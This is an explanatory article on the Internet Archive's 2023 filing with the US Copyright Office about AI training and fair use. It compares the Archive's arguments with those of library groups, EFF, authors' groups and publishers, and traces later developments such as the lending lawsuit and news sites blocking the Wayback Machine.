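# The Internet Archive's Comments to the US Copyright Office's 2023 Inquiry on Artificial Intelligence

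## What did the Copyright Office ask in 2023, and why did the Internet Archive answer?

The Internet Archive is a non-profit digital library in San Francisco. It runs the Wayback Machine, a free service that shows web pages as they looked on earlier dates, and it also scans books and digitizes old recordings. On 30 October 2023 it filed comments with the US Copyright Office, which was studying how copyright law applies to artificial intelligence (AI). The study dealt mainly with generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or video after training on many existing works. Much of that training material is under copyright, and developers often had not asked the owners for permission. In its summary of the filing, the Internet Archive said that existing copyright law was adequate to deal with this and that generative AI did not require new copyright laws.

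### The inquiry

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyright claims, conducts studies and advises Congress under title 17 of the US Code. Its conclusions about AI training may persuade a judge or a senator, but they do not decide who has infringed a copyright. Federal courts decide that, except in small claims that a board within the Office can hear if the accused party does not opt out. By August 2023, at least seven suits over generative AI were under way in the federal courts, including suits by authors against OpenAI and Meta and by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI.

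Some of the pressure for a study came from Congress. In October 2022 Senators Chris Coons and Thom Tillis asked for guidance on what the law around generative AI should be, and in December the U.S. Copyright Office replied that it intended to publish a notice of inquiry. The Office launched an AI initiative in March 2023 and heard nearly 90 participants in four online listening sessions that April and May. On 30 August it put its questions to the public in a Notice of Inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

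The Notice has 34 numbered questions, many with sub-questions, and the Office did not expect anyone to answer them all. It asked whether new legislation was warranted (question 5) and when training on copyrighted works without permission would count as fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying (question 8). Under question 8, it also asked whether market harm should mean competition with one particular work, with everything by the same author, or with the whole class of works. It asked whether it matters if researchers build a dataset for noncommercial purposes and a company later adapts it. It also asked how the analysis should apply to those who collect and distribute training material but don't train models themselves, a description that could fit a library whose collections AI developers use.

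The Office then asked whether developers should need copyright owners' consent before training on their works, or whether owners should only be able to opt out. It also asked whether licensing was feasible and what kind would work: direct deals with owners, collective licences from an organization that pools many owners' rights, or a compulsory licence, under which Congress lets anyone who pays a set royalty use the works. In question 13 it asked how a licensing requirement would affect the development of generative AI, and in question 15 whether developers should keep and disclose records of what they trained on. The remaining questions were mostly about AI output: who, if anyone, is its author; who is liable if it infringes; whether it needs a label; and what to do about imitations of a person's voice or an artist's style.

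Initial comments were first due on 18 October 2023, and replies to other commenters on 15 November. In September the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) moved these deadlines to 30 October and 29 November, and on 15 November it extended the reply deadline to 6 December. The Archive's filing was one of more than 10,000 comments received by December, according to *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the Office's web page on the initiative. When the Office addresses one of the Archive's arguments in its later reports, which came out in parts in 2024 and 2025, it may well be answering someone else who made the same argument.

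### Fair use and its neighbours

Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors, not by consulting a closed list of permitted uses. The factors are the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work (a novel gets stronger protection than a tide table); how much of the work the user took; and how the use affects the market for the work or its value. A critic who quotes one paragraph of a new novel to attack it is an easy case for fair use, because the purpose is criticism, the amount is tiny, and the quotation doesn't replace the novel.

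Much of the argument over AI concerns the first factor, especially whether a use is transformative. A use is transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character from the original, which weighs towards fair use. Google, for example, scanned millions of library books so that people could search them and see short extracts, and in 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this was fair use. It is debatable whether training a generative model is also transformative. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, argues that it is, because developers copy the works for the further purpose of creating new AI. Even on that view, the outputs need a separate analysis, use by use.

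Text and data mining means analysing a large collection of works by computer to find patterns or facts. A historian might run 10,000 copyrighted novels from the 1990s through a program to see how often the characters talk about money. Counting doesn't infringe copyright, but the historian usually has to copy the novels first, and that copying needs a legal justification. The Office had already considered this in 2021, in a proceeding it holds every three years on exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, concluded then that the case law did not make all text and data mining fair use. She did recommend a narrow exemption for researchers with a particular set of questions who would look at the full text only to verify their results and would not use the works for their expression. Commenters in 2023 could therefore reasonably say that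 earlier law had dealt with mining, but not that the Office considered all mining fair use.

The reasoning behind such exemptions is called nonconsumptive (or non-expressive) use: a machine copies a work to analyse it, and nobody reads or enjoys the work itself. Plagiarism software, for example, stores thousands of student essays only to compare new ones with them. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, applied the idea to AI at the first listening session, on 19 April 2023. In the official transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Literary Works, Including Software, Listening Session* (2023), he calls the copying needed to collect training data for large language models "a classic form of non-expressive use" and cites the court decisions that upheld plagiarism checking, Google's book search and HathiTrust, a digital library consortium. But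 he adds that the biggest models may memorize their training data well enough to produce infringing works, a complication the older cases did not have.

### What the Archive had at stake

The Archive depends on fair use for its daily work. Lila Bailey of the Internet Archive says its web collection holds more than 850 billion pages and grows by hundreds of millions a day. Copyright covers most web pages from the moment somebody writes them, and no library could ask permission for each one. Bailey says people broadly consider fair use to be what makes web archiving possible. Others rely on the archived pages. The Archive has repaired over 19 million dead links on Wikipedia, and in 2023 it attested to 450 affidavits in cases that used archived pages as evidence. Bailey says fair use also covers the Archive's collection of over a million owners' manuals and instruction sheets.

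Web archives and AI developers both use software to copy enormous numbers of pages without asking permission, so the Archive has an interest in AI rules that has little to do with chatbots. If Congress required a licence for that kind of copying, it would have to write the requirement carefully to cover AI developers without also covering web archives.

The Archive also uses machine learning itself, and its policy counsel, Peter Routhier, gave the Office several examples at the April session. Machine learning has greatly improved optical character recognition, which turns scans of printed pages into searchable text. Newer large language models help to write summaries and extract metadata, such as the titles and dates a catalogue needs. These tools help with Democracy's Library, a project to digitize government documents that often exist only on paper and that no company has a commercial reason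 to scan. *Internet Archive weighs in on Artificial Intelligence at the Copyright Office* (Routhier, 2023), a written account from later that month, credits the better text recognition to long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network suited to sequences such as a line of letters. It adds that AI tools had helped to improve the Archive's collection of 78 rpm records, which are around a century old.

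Most of these uses are routine. The catalogue entry for the Internet Archive (2023) reply comments on access to electronic works records that a text-recognition program called Tesseract read the document automatically. The Archive sent those comments to the Copyright Office on the same day, 30 October. Nobody at the April session complained about such software, though its usefulness does not show that training a system to write novels is fair. The Office said in the Notice that it had framed its questions about training broadly to include models that generate nothing, so a rule drafted with ChatGPT in mind could also apply to the software a library uses in scanning.

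Routhier spoke on the second panel, alongside representatives of publishers, news organizations, investors and open-licensing groups, who each had about three minutes for an opening statement. He began with the purpose of copyright, which in the Supreme Court's words is "to increase and not to impede the harvest of knowledge". Near the end he said, "We should let the robots read". He repeated the line in the written account, where he claimed that letting them read was lawful as well as sensible. Later in the panel, he said that the existing copyright structure was working fine, questioned demands for compensation, and urged the Office to pay as much attention to non-commercial uses as to commercial ones. He pointed to the European Union, where research organizations and cultural heritage institutions have a mining exception separate from the one for commercial users.

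### The lawsuit over lending

Less than four weeks before that session, the Archive had lost a fair use case of its own. In June 2020 four large publishers (Hachette, HarperCollins, John Wiley & Sons and Penguin Random House) had sued it for scanning printed books and lending out the scans. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024) reports that the suit covered 127 books. In this practice, which libraries call controlled digital lending, a library scans a printed copy it owns and lends the scan under technical restrictions to one reader at a time, so that it never has more copies out than it owns. During the pandemic the Archive dropped the one-to-one limit for a while, calling the program the National Emergency Library, and this drew much of the early attention. But according to Routhier, about 99 per cent of the argument in the court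 papers concerned ordinary controlled lending.

Judge John Koeltl of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled for the publishers on 24 March 2023, without a trial. He wrote that the Archive's defence rested on the idea that anyone who lawfully acquires a printed book may copy it and distribute the copy in its place, as long as the printed book stays on the shelf. *Internet Archive Loses Lawsuit* (2023), in the magazine Locus, quotes his central conclusion that "no case or legal principle supports that notion".

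The Archive appealed, and the appeal was still pending when it filed its AI comments in October. HathiTrust warned the appeals court in a supporting brief that a broad ruling could affect many other digital library practices, and the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries made a similar argument. On 4 September 2024 the Second Circuit, which had earlier approved Google's book search, affirmed the judgment. Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* reports that the court found all four fair use factors favoured the publishers. The court did not accept that turning a printed book into a digital one was transformative.

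The lending case and the training question are different in law, although the lending case may make the Internet Archive look like an odd adviser on fair use. Both involve copying whole books, so they are alike in the amount taken, but they differ in who gets the copy. A borrower reads a scan for the same reason anybody reads the printed book, and the scan can replace a sale or a licensed ebook, which weighs heavily against fair use under the first and fourth factors. In text and data mining, no reader gets the copy. The output is a word count or a search result, which nobody uses as a substitute for the book. Derek Slater, who represented Creative Commons at the April session, cited older software cases to argue that copying an entire work can be legitimate as an intermediate step. In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, the courts held that it was fair for companies to copy whole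 programs in order to get at the parts that copyright does not protect and build compatible products.

Generative AI makes the distinction less clear, because people read its output. At the session, Sy Damle, a lawyer for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that a model's output resembles a particular training work only in the rarest cases. Cynthia Arato, for the News Media Alliance, disputed this for text and complained that chatbots answer questions with publishers' material while the publishers lose visits to their sites. To the extent that she is right, training is more like the copying over which the Archive lost, at least under the fourth factor.

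## What did the Internet Archive argue?

The Internet Archive summarized its filing in a blog post on 2 November 2023, three days after submitting it. Most of what follows about the filing comes from that post. Two more lines come from a reader who objected to the filing and quoted from it below the post.

The Archive argued that copyright law needed no change because training AI models on copyrighted works will generally be fair use. But it accepted that generative AI raises many policy problems, some of which may call for legislation outside copyright.

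### The fair use argument

The Archive first argued that copyright law has been adapting to disruptive technologies since its earliest days. It said fair use is the part of the law that adapts most easily, because courts look at the facts of each new use. It added that fair use had already dealt with earlier kinds of machine learning and with text and data mining.

The decisions people usually cite for this come from the Second Circuit. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a group of university libraries had pooled millions of scanned books and let people search the full text. For a book still in copyright, the results showed only which pages contained the search term and how often it appeared on each. The court held that copying whole books to build the search tool was fair use. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the results also included snippets, each about an eighth of a page long.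 The court approved these too, but it relied on the limits Google had set. A search returned at most three snippets from any book, and Google permanently withheld parts of every book, so a user could not piece together a usable copy even by running many searches.

The Archive then extended its argument from search to AI training. According to the reader who quoted the filing, the Archive agreed with the Library Copyright Alliance, the joint copyright policy body of two large American library associations, that data collection and nonconsumptive uses for training "will generally be a fair use". The reasoning is that a developer copies books for a machine to process, much as Google did. If such copying is fair when it produces a search index, it should generally be fair when it produces a model, and courts can reach that conclusion under existing law.

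The word "generally" allows for exceptions. A court could still rule against a developer who took the books from a pirate site, for example, or whose model reproduces long passages from them. The claim was also a prediction, because in October 2023 no American court had yet decided whether training a generative model was fair use.

### Ten thousand novels

Suppose a library owns 10,000 novels, all still in copyright. It scans them and puts the scans to four different uses.

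It might start by counting words to find when "phone" replaced "telephone". Under the Archive's argument, the copying is fair use because the output is a table of numbers and nobody has read the scans. The judges in the Google case wrote approvingly of a similar tool, which charts how often words appear in books from different years.

Next, the library might build a full-text search. A reader types "lighthouse" and gets a list of titles and page numbers. The court approved something very similar in HathiTrust, so the library's legal protection is strongest here. The library would lose that protection if it showed readers whole chapters, because the scan could then replace the book, as in the lending case.

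The library might also train a model to sort books by genre. Librarians label 2,000 of the novels with genres such as western or romance, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels. The model then sorts the other 8,000. This is AI training on the full text of copyrighted books, but the model outputs only genre labels, which nobody would read in place of the books. The Archive's argument easily applies to this use, but a law that required a licence for all AI training would also require one here.

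Finally, the library uses the same scans to train a model to write novels, and again nobody reads the scans. By the Archive's argument, this training will generally be fair as well. If a generated novel copies too much of an existing book, that book's copyright owner can sue over the novel. But people will read the generated novels, and some may read them instead of one of the 10,000 books.

### From analysing works to generating them

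The Internet Archive's argument depends on the claim that copying novels has the same legal character whether a machine uses the copies to sort novels or to write them. The HathiTrust and Google decisions don't establish this, because neither case involved a machine that wrote anything.

Sy Damle, the lawyer for Andreessen Horowitz, gave the fullest defence of the claim at the April 2023 listening session. In the U.S. Copyright Office's transcript, he says that a language model learns statistical facts about language, which nobody owns. For instance, it learns that "Today is a" is far more likely to lead to "Tuesday" or "beautiful day" than to "green", and that "Tuesday" becomes the better guess if the word "rain" is nearby. Damle also cited researchers who had tried to make an image generator reproduce 350,000 pictures from its training set. They succeeded with about 100 of them, or 0.03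 per cent.

Cynthia Arato, for the News Media Alliance, answered that it was artificial to describe the copying as a way to work out one word after another, because the words form sentences, paragraphs and entire creative works. She added that some systems could already write whole paragraphs in the style of particular authors. Damle replied that copyright doesn't protect style, and that nobody would call it infringement if he collected all of Stephen King's books to learn to write like him.

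Damle is right about style, but that doesn't settle the matter. A model that writes readable novels has to learn much more than which words tend to follow "Today is a", including how a scene builds, when a character should interrupt, and how much to leave out. Some of this is technique, which anyone is free to use, and some is close to the expression that copyright protects.

Damle's own account of the case law raises a further difficulty. He said that courts judge an intermediate copy by its purpose and the final output. If so, it isn't enough that nobody reads the scans, and an output of page numbers helps the defence much more than an output of new novels. The Register of Copyrights later rejected the non-expressive argument for generative models, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report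 On AI Training* faults the Office for concentrating on how people might eventually use a model when the use in question was training. So even people who think training is fair disagree about whether a court should consider the later use.

The first court rulings on the question favoured the developers. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) reports that the courts in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* both held that training language models on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The courts differed over pirated copies and parts of the market-harm analysis. Both rulings would help the imaginary library because it bought its novels, but evidence that the generated novels were taking sales from the originals could still weaken its case.

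### Three principles for any new rules

The Archive also said that three principles guided its comments. These principles are useful even to someone who doubts the fair use argument, because they concern what Congress should do if it decides to legislate anyway.

The Archive argued that lawmakers should regulate AI as a whole and not through copyright alone. It quoted the Library Copyright Alliance's point that AI may disrupt many professions, not just creative ones, and that the response, such as retraining through community colleges and public libraries, should cover the whole economy. If an illustrator and a call-centre worker both lost their jobs to AI, a new copyright royalty might help the illustrator but would do nothing for the call-centre worker. This is a good reply to people who want copyright law to protect jobs, but a weaker one to an illustrator who objects that a company used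 her drawings without asking, since retraining doesn't address that complaint.

Under the same principle, the Archive warned that the usual copyright remedy of new rights and licensing markets could worsen inequality, surveillance and "monopolistic behavior of Big Tech and Big Media". Its post doesn't explain how, but others at the April session explained part of it. Damle said that if developers had to pay for training data, only the richest companies could build models, and they would keep them closed. (His client invests in AI companies, so it had its own reasons to oppose the cost.) Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance, who was arguing for the copyright owners, said that individual creators have little or no negotiating power with AI developers. If he is right, the money from a licensing market might go mostly to owners of large catalogues. The reader who quoted the filing objected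 to the Archive making this argument, writing that generative AI was itself a product of surveillance and monopoly because it depends on wholesale scraping by the largest corporations or by startups they fund. The two worries are compatible, since free training data may favour big technology companies and paid training data may favour them even more.

The Archive's second principle is that lawmakers should judge any proposal by its effect on the public's access to information, knowledge and culture. It quoted the Google decision, in which the court called the public the "ultimate, primary intended beneficiary" of copyright. If a proposal would reduce access, the Archive said, lawmakers should reject it or balance it with exceptions. A law that made OpenAI pay for its training data but exempted libraries and web archives might well pass this test, even though the Archive thought such a law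 unnecessary.

At the listening session, Routhier made a related point about licensing that isn't in the summary of the filing. He told the Office that much training data comes from Wikipedia, open-source software and general web content. Trade groups that ask for consent or payment don't fully represent the people who wrote this material, he said, and their schemes raise questions of practicability. The Internet Archive explained the practical problem in its post about the session. Millions or even billions of people have written things on the open web, and because copyright arises without registration, there is no list of owners. The Archive thought it neither possible nor sensible to look for them all and negotiate with each. That is surely right about old forum posts but much less persuasive about the 10,000 novels, since a novel normally names its publisher in the first few pages. The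 difficulty of finding owners supports an exception for the open web better than it supports one for books or newspapers.

The third principle is that universities, libraries and similar institutions must be able to keep giving the public reliable news, research and other information. The Archive thought that strong libraries could offset some of the damage AI may do to the supply of trustworthy information. It also wanted libraries to be able to offer generative AI tools to their patrons. The Archive already had some experience with AI. At its annual celebration in October 2023, according to its blog, a developer said that a custom model for finding the edges of scanned pages had let staff work twice as fast, and that AI help with describing magazines and newspapers had cut the time per item from 40 minutes to 10. The Archive also runs a research service called ARCH, which turns web archives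 into datasets for scholars to analyse, such as the extracted text of every page in a collection or a map of the links between sites. Although these services are very different from chatbots, several of them depend on the same freedom to copy and process works in bulk.

The reader also quoted a line on transparency, in which the Archive wanted lawmakers to draft disclosure rules carefully, "so as not to discourage AI companies from disclosing data provenance". The worry makes sense where disclosure is voluntary. A company that publishes a list of its training books gives every author on the list a reason to sue, so it may prefer to publish nothing. The reader thought the Archive's position came close to trusting the companies to regulate themselves, and called it a form of regulatory capture. The objection has some merit, because Congress could make disclosure compulsory and penalize companies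 that stay silent. Routhier had himself told the Office in April that it was not always clear where training data came from.

### The British submission of 2025

In February 2025 the Internet Archive responded to a UK government consultation on copyright and AI. The government was considering letting developers mine copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Britain's main newspapers had just run identical front pages under the slogan "Make It Fair", which the Archive called a stunt. It believed the papers wanted a law that would make training AI models in Britain impossible, or at least very expensive.

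The submission was largely about libraries and universities. Britain has a list of specific copyright exceptions rather than an open-ended fair use doctrine. Since 2014, one of them has let people copy works they can lawfully read in order to analyse them by computer for noncommercial research. The Archive urged the government to keep some exception of this kind but called the current version burdensome. The Archive said that if a library scans physical material for one project, the rules require somebody to scan it again for the next. On that reading, a university that scanned 5,000 pamphlets from the 1980s to study their spelling couldn't pass the files to another of its researchers who was studying the history of medicine.

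The Archive also warned that, without a change in the law, British universities and libraries might be unable to join many research projects with partners abroad. It had studied this problem in a project with the UC Berkeley Library on cross-border text and data mining. The project team found that legal uncertainty hinders American researchers, and that differences between national laws may tempt them to work wherever the rules are loosest.

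The Archive told the US government that no new copyright law was needed, but it asked the British government to improve an existing one. Its aim was the same in both countries. The advice differed because American courts can extend fair use to a new kind of research without waiting for Congress, while a British library that falls outside the listed exceptions needs Parliament to change the law.

The Archive's emphasis shifted towards noncommercial users, including in its June 2025 comment on the Bartz ruling. In that comment, quoted by Reece (2025), the Archive said that copying for "non-commercial, transformative purposes" can be lawful, and gave AI training as an example alongside making books searchable and preserving web pages. This is more cautious than "will generally be a fair use", and narrower than the ruling, which favoured a commercial developer.

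### News publishers and the Wayback Machine

In 2026 the access principle faced an obstacle created by publishers rather than legislation. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported in January that the Guardian, the New York Times, the Financial Times and many Gannett newspapers were blocking the Archive or limiting what it could collect. They feared that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive's copies. In Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, the Times complains that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to its content, including to AI companies, without authorization. The Guardian's concern was the Archive's API, which lets software request material automatically.

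The restrictions were widespread by the spring. In April, Lozo (2026) cited a count of 241 sites that blocked the Archive's crawler, with 23 news organizations among those blocking it. Deck and Tameez (2026) found more than 340 local news sites restricting the Archive in the United States alone, but no publisher had confirmed to them that an AI company had scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine. Scraping may still have happened, because publishers can't see who visits the Archive's servers, but the lack of confirmed cases suggests that most publishers acted as a precaution.

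The Internet Archive replies that it built the Wayback Machine for human readers, and that it limits the rate of requests, filters traffic and watches for new scraping patterns. TagTeam's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026) reports that Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, calls the service "collateral damage" in a conflict between AI companies and publishers.

The public lost access here under the law that the Archive had called adequate, so anyone who applies the access principle has to ask what will happen to access if the law stays as it is, not only what a proposed law would do. The Archive's preferred reading of fair use may even make such blocking more likely, because a publisher that can't stop AI training in court has more reason to put up technical barriers, which also keep out libraries. But a licensing market could have the same effect, since a newspaper that sells its back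 issues to AI companies won't want a free copy elsewhere. The reports from 2026 don't show which effect is stronger.

Fair use can help the Archive with only some of these restrictions. Website owners often use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to copy their pages. Derek Slater of Creative Commons said at the April session that libraries might decide to copy such pages anyway as part of their archival mission, and he thought it was good that the law didn't prohibit this. But a publisher can also configure its servers to block the Archive's crawler, and fair use doesn't require a publisher to send a library its pages.

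## How did its position compare with those of other libraries and of publishers?

Other library and civil liberties groups took much the same position as the Internet Archive in their comments to the Copyright Office. Groups representing publishers and authors disagreed with most of it. These groups could read the libraries' arguments in October and respond in December, so their reply comments are fairly close to a direct debate.

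### Does training use an author's expression?

The Library Copyright Alliance (2023) said in its July 2023 principles that feeding copyrighted works into a large language model "generally is a fair use", and that precedent had established this. Authors Alliance (2023), a non-profit for writers who want their work to reach a wide audience, told the Office that training has a different purpose from the works themselves, whether a company or a university does it.

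The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, gave the most concrete explanation. According to its *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023), a model mostly learns things that nobody owns, such as the facts that limes are green, cats have four legs, and certain plot twists are common. In training, the model picks up what many works share, and shared elements are the least likely to be original.

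The Association of American Publishers rejected this description. In its *Reply Comments* (2023), it argued that training "solely extracts the exact expressive choices" an author made, meaning the words and their order, and not the author's facts or ideas. It cited chatbots' tendency to invent facts as evidence that they don't understand ideas.

Suppose a novel opens, "The lighthouse had been dark for eleven years, and nobody in the village would say why." Anyone may write another story about a dark lighthouse and a secretive village, because copyright protects how an author tells a story, not the idea behind it. But a language model trains by predicting each word from the words before it, so the publishers are right that training uses the author's sentences and not a summary of the plot. EFF's argument concerns what stays in the model afterwards, which, after thousands of novels, may be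 little more than a statistical association between villages with lighthouses and secrets.

The word "solely" is too strong, though. Machine translation, which EFF gave as an example of useful generative AI, replaces every word and keeps most of the meaning. A system that had learned only authors' exact words could hardly do that. Even the Authors Guild (2023), which represents professional writers, quoted a computer scientist's testimony to Congress that AI systems learn ideas, opinions and some common-sense reasoning from their training texts. The Guild offered this as proof that training uses expressive content, but copyright doesn't protect ideas, and the publishers had said that models don't extract them.

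The Authors Guild was more persuasive about why developers want books. It quoted a 2015 machine-learning paper that described books as useful for showing how a character looks and how feelings develop through a story. A model that needed only grammar could learn it from duller text. The Copyright Alliance (2023), an umbrella group for copyright owners, added in its reply comments that spellcheckers had analysed sentence structure for years without copying works on this scale. Damle's comparison with a person who learns from Stephen King's books is one possible answer. The Authors Guild objected to such comparisons because somebody usually pays for the books that people learn from. This is a good objection to training on pirated books but a weaker one to training on books a library has bought.

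The U.S. Copyright Office lists the University of California, Berkeley's library among the commenters who said that models don't contain their training examples and only learn from them by abstraction. This is probably the libraries' best argument. If so, a model is not itself a copy or adaptation of the works it was trained on, even if its developer copied them to make it. But the Authors Guild reported that several chatbots had produced passages identical to published text. EFF accepted that a model can memorize an image that appears many times in its training data, though it called this rare. Berkeley's argument therefore works only for books that left no more than general traces in a model, which excludes any whose text the model can reproduce.

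The publishers' side had another argument, which doesn't depend on what is inside the model, so someone could accept everything EFF and Berkeley said about how models learn and still find it convincing. Like Damle in April, the Copyright Alliance said that courts judge intermediate copying by its ultimate purpose. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, a search engine copied photographs from the web and shrank them to thumbnails, and the court found this fair because the thumbnails helped people find images. In the same way, the Copyright Alliance argued, a court should look past training to the pictures a generator produces, which may compete with the ones it trained on.

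The two sides also measured competition differently. EFF and Authors Alliance thought only the market for the copied work counts, so a thriller writer would have to show harm to sales of the thriller that was copied. In the summary of its initial comments, the Authors Guild warned that AI-made works could flood the market, which might hurt the writer even if none resembled that thriller. This harm is called market dilution. The News/Media Alliance (2023), which represents news publishers, complained that its members had to "train their replacements".

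Some of the disagreement was about how broad a rule anyone was proposing. The Copyright Alliance argued at length against the idea that training is "categorically" fair use, but the library groups had said that it is "generally" fair use. The Authors Guild conceded that training on some lower-value material might be fair use, and contrasted published novels with social media posts. The Association of American Publishers came closest to ruling out fair use altogether, saying it saw no "colorable application of fair use" that could excuse wholesale copying for training.

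### Can licensing work?

The Library Copyright Alliance argued that paying owners was "neither appropriate nor feasible" because a large language model trains on tens or hundreds of millions of works and each contributes next to nothing. If a developer set aside $50 million for 100 million works, each would earn 50 cents, before the cost of finding the owners. Like the Archive, Authors Alliance doubted that all the owners could be found. It couldn't think of a suitable body to run collective licensing, and it noted that the Office's earlier inquiries into the idea had failed.

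Two of the opponents answered the library group by name. The Authors Guild said that nobody should escape liability just because their infringements are too numerous to count. The Copyright Alliance pointed out that the third fair use factor concerns how much of the original a user takes, and that developers take whole works. Both points are sound, but they don't show that anyone could administer the payments. The Copyright Alliance also described image models that users had fine-tuned, or trained further, on as few as 20 works by one illustrator, a set small enough for every picture to matter.

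The argument from scale can also support copyright holders, because if one novel contributes almost nothing to a model, a developer can leave out a novelist who refuses with little loss. The Copyright Alliance said that developers may want to train on everything but don't need to, and that some successful ones don't scrape the internet indiscriminately.

In its initial comments, the Copyright Alliance (2023) cited Adobe's Firefly, which trained on proprietary or licensed works, and an image generator that Getty Images had released with the chipmaker Nvidia. It said that AI companies were signing new licences every day, but admitted that the vast majority of the works they used were still unlicensed. For books, the Authors Guild called licensing "eminently feasible" and said that it was building a collective system. That system still faced legal obstacles, and the Guild had asked for an exemption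 from antitrust law so that authors could negotiate prices together.

EFF shared the Archive's fear that licensing would concentrate power. It said that a permission requirement would limit competition to companies that already own a large collection of images or can make a deal with a company that does. Getty's generator fits this description well, since Nvidia had a deal with Getty, which owned the images. The generator shows that licensed training is possible, but it also gives some support to EFF's prediction that only such companies would be able to compete.

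The Association of American Publishers thought leniency was the greater danger. It said past policy mistakes had already let technology companies reach "monopoly-like market dominance", and that some AI developers were worth $80–90 billion and could afford to pay. That argument is fair for the richest developers, but not for a university laboratory or a company with ten employees. The Copyright Alliance argued that royalties would increase competition because they would reach individual creators as well as large companies. Whether royalties reached individual creators would depend heavily on how a scheme divided the money, which the Alliance treated as a separate question.

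### New laws and disclosure

The Archive's claim that existing copyright law was adequate was less controversial than its view of fair use, since both supporters and opponents of that view expected to win under the current statute. The Library Copyright Alliance called the Copyright Act "fully capable" of dealing with AI without amendment, and repeated the point in October in its *LCA Comments on the Inquiry Concerning AI and Copyright* (2023). The Copyright Alliance also called current law "fit for purpose", at least for deciding fair use case by case, and opposed copying other countries' exceptions for AI.

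The Association of American Publishers said that "corrective legislation may be necessary" if courts allowed wholesale training without permission. Knowledgespeak, a publishing trade digest, reports that the Library Copyright Alliance later advised the White House to seek legislation if courts restricted generative AI. The alliance's *Statement on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless described existing law as adequate.

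Authors Alliance warned more generally against legislating while a technology is young, citing the much-criticized Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which tried to regulate copyright online. EFF argued that Congress should be slow to add copyright restrictions because they can last for 70 years after an author's death. The Authors Guild wanted much more from Congress, including mandatory disclosure of the works used in training and new rights over an author's recognizable style.

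On disclosure, the Association of American Publishers argued that copyright owners can't ask for payment unless they know who used their works. It added that good records might allow royalties based on how much a work contributed to an output. It thought disclosure would be a modest burden, since AI companies already comply with reporting rules under privacy law, and it dismissed Meta's objection that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The Internet Archive worried that a badly drafted rule would discourage companies from making disclosures and from citing "trustworthy sources".

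| Group | Is training fair use? | Would licensing work? | Is new copyright law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Archive | Generally | It could worsen inequality and monopoly | No |
| Library Copyright Alliance | Generally | No | No |
| Authors Alliance | Yes | No | No; wait and see |
| EFF | In most circumstances | No; it would limit competition | Not for training |
| Copyright Alliance | Case by case, with no general rule | Yes | No, and no new exceptions |
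| Authors Guild | Perhaps for some lower-value material | Yes, through collective licences | Yes |
| Association of American Publishers | No | Yes | Perhaps, if courts allow unlicensed training |

### Where the Archive differed from its allies

The Internet Archive took its passage about retraining workers and its view of fair use from the Library Copyright Alliance, but it reworded the latter. The Library Copyright Alliance had written about the "ingestion" of works to create models and training databases. The Internet Archive wrote about "data collection and nonconsumptive uses" for training, which makes it explicit that fair use extends to collecting the material. This matters to a web archive because other people may train models on the pages it collects. The Copyright Alliance, by contrast, defined ingestion to include collecting works for training even when somebody else trains the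 model, so its complaint would also apply to a library that built such a dataset.

The allies also disagreed about opting out. The Library Copyright Alliance said that owners who didn't want AI companies to use their works could block crawlers with robots.txt. EFF answered the Office's question by saying that "there is no opting out of fair use". The Copyright Alliance thought robots.txt was inadequate because a photographer can't realistically make every client who puts a picture in an advertisement block crawlers from the page. The Library Copyright Alliance's advice was also awkward for the Archive, because websites later blocked the Wayback Machine.

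Commenters were similarly split over who should pay when a model's output copies a protected work. The Library Copyright Alliance said an owner who had registered the work in time could seek statutory damages from both the AI provider and the user. EFF thought a user who deliberately prompts a model to copy a work should be liable, and the developer only rarely. The library group's position fits better with the claim that existing law is enough, because it gives authors a remedy against a company that can afford to pay damages.

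Berkeley put more weight on scholarship. Digital Scholarship, a research digest, reports that three members of Berkeley's library staff called the fair use treatment of AI training "essential to protecting research". If scholars could train models only on works out of copyright, they could use them to study Edith Wharton's early novels but not Toni Morrison's. Contracts are a further problem, because a court ruling in favour of fair use would do little for a scholar whose library had signed a licence giving up that right. The University of California (2024) said that its libraries try to keep publishers from writing such restrictions into licences, and noted that in more than forty countries publishers can't use contracts to override copyright exceptions for research.

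The dispute covered scholars' research as well as whether AI companies should pay. The Copyright Alliance suggested that the Office's 2021 exemption might mean that text and data mining is probably not fair use unless researchers meet all of the exemption's conditions, such as owning their copies and keeping them secure.

The Archive's most distinctive idea was to judge every proposal by its effect on public access to knowledge. The publishers, the Authors Guild and the Copyright Alliance didn't mention the Archive in their reply comments, but the Copyright Alliance warned the Office not to draw conclusions from such omissions, because there were too many comments to answer. The Association of American Publishers did argue that licence fees help to pay for new books. A rule that reduces access today might therefore leave the public more to read in twenty years, and anyone applying the Archive's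 test would have to estimate both effects.

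## How did the Copyright Office's reports treat these arguments?

The Copyright Office has so far answered the 2023 comments in three parts. Part 1 (July 2024) covers digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a real person's voice or appearance, and Part 2 (January 2025) covers whether copyright protects AI output. Part 3, released on 9 May 2025, covers training, the subject of the Internet Archive's main arguments.

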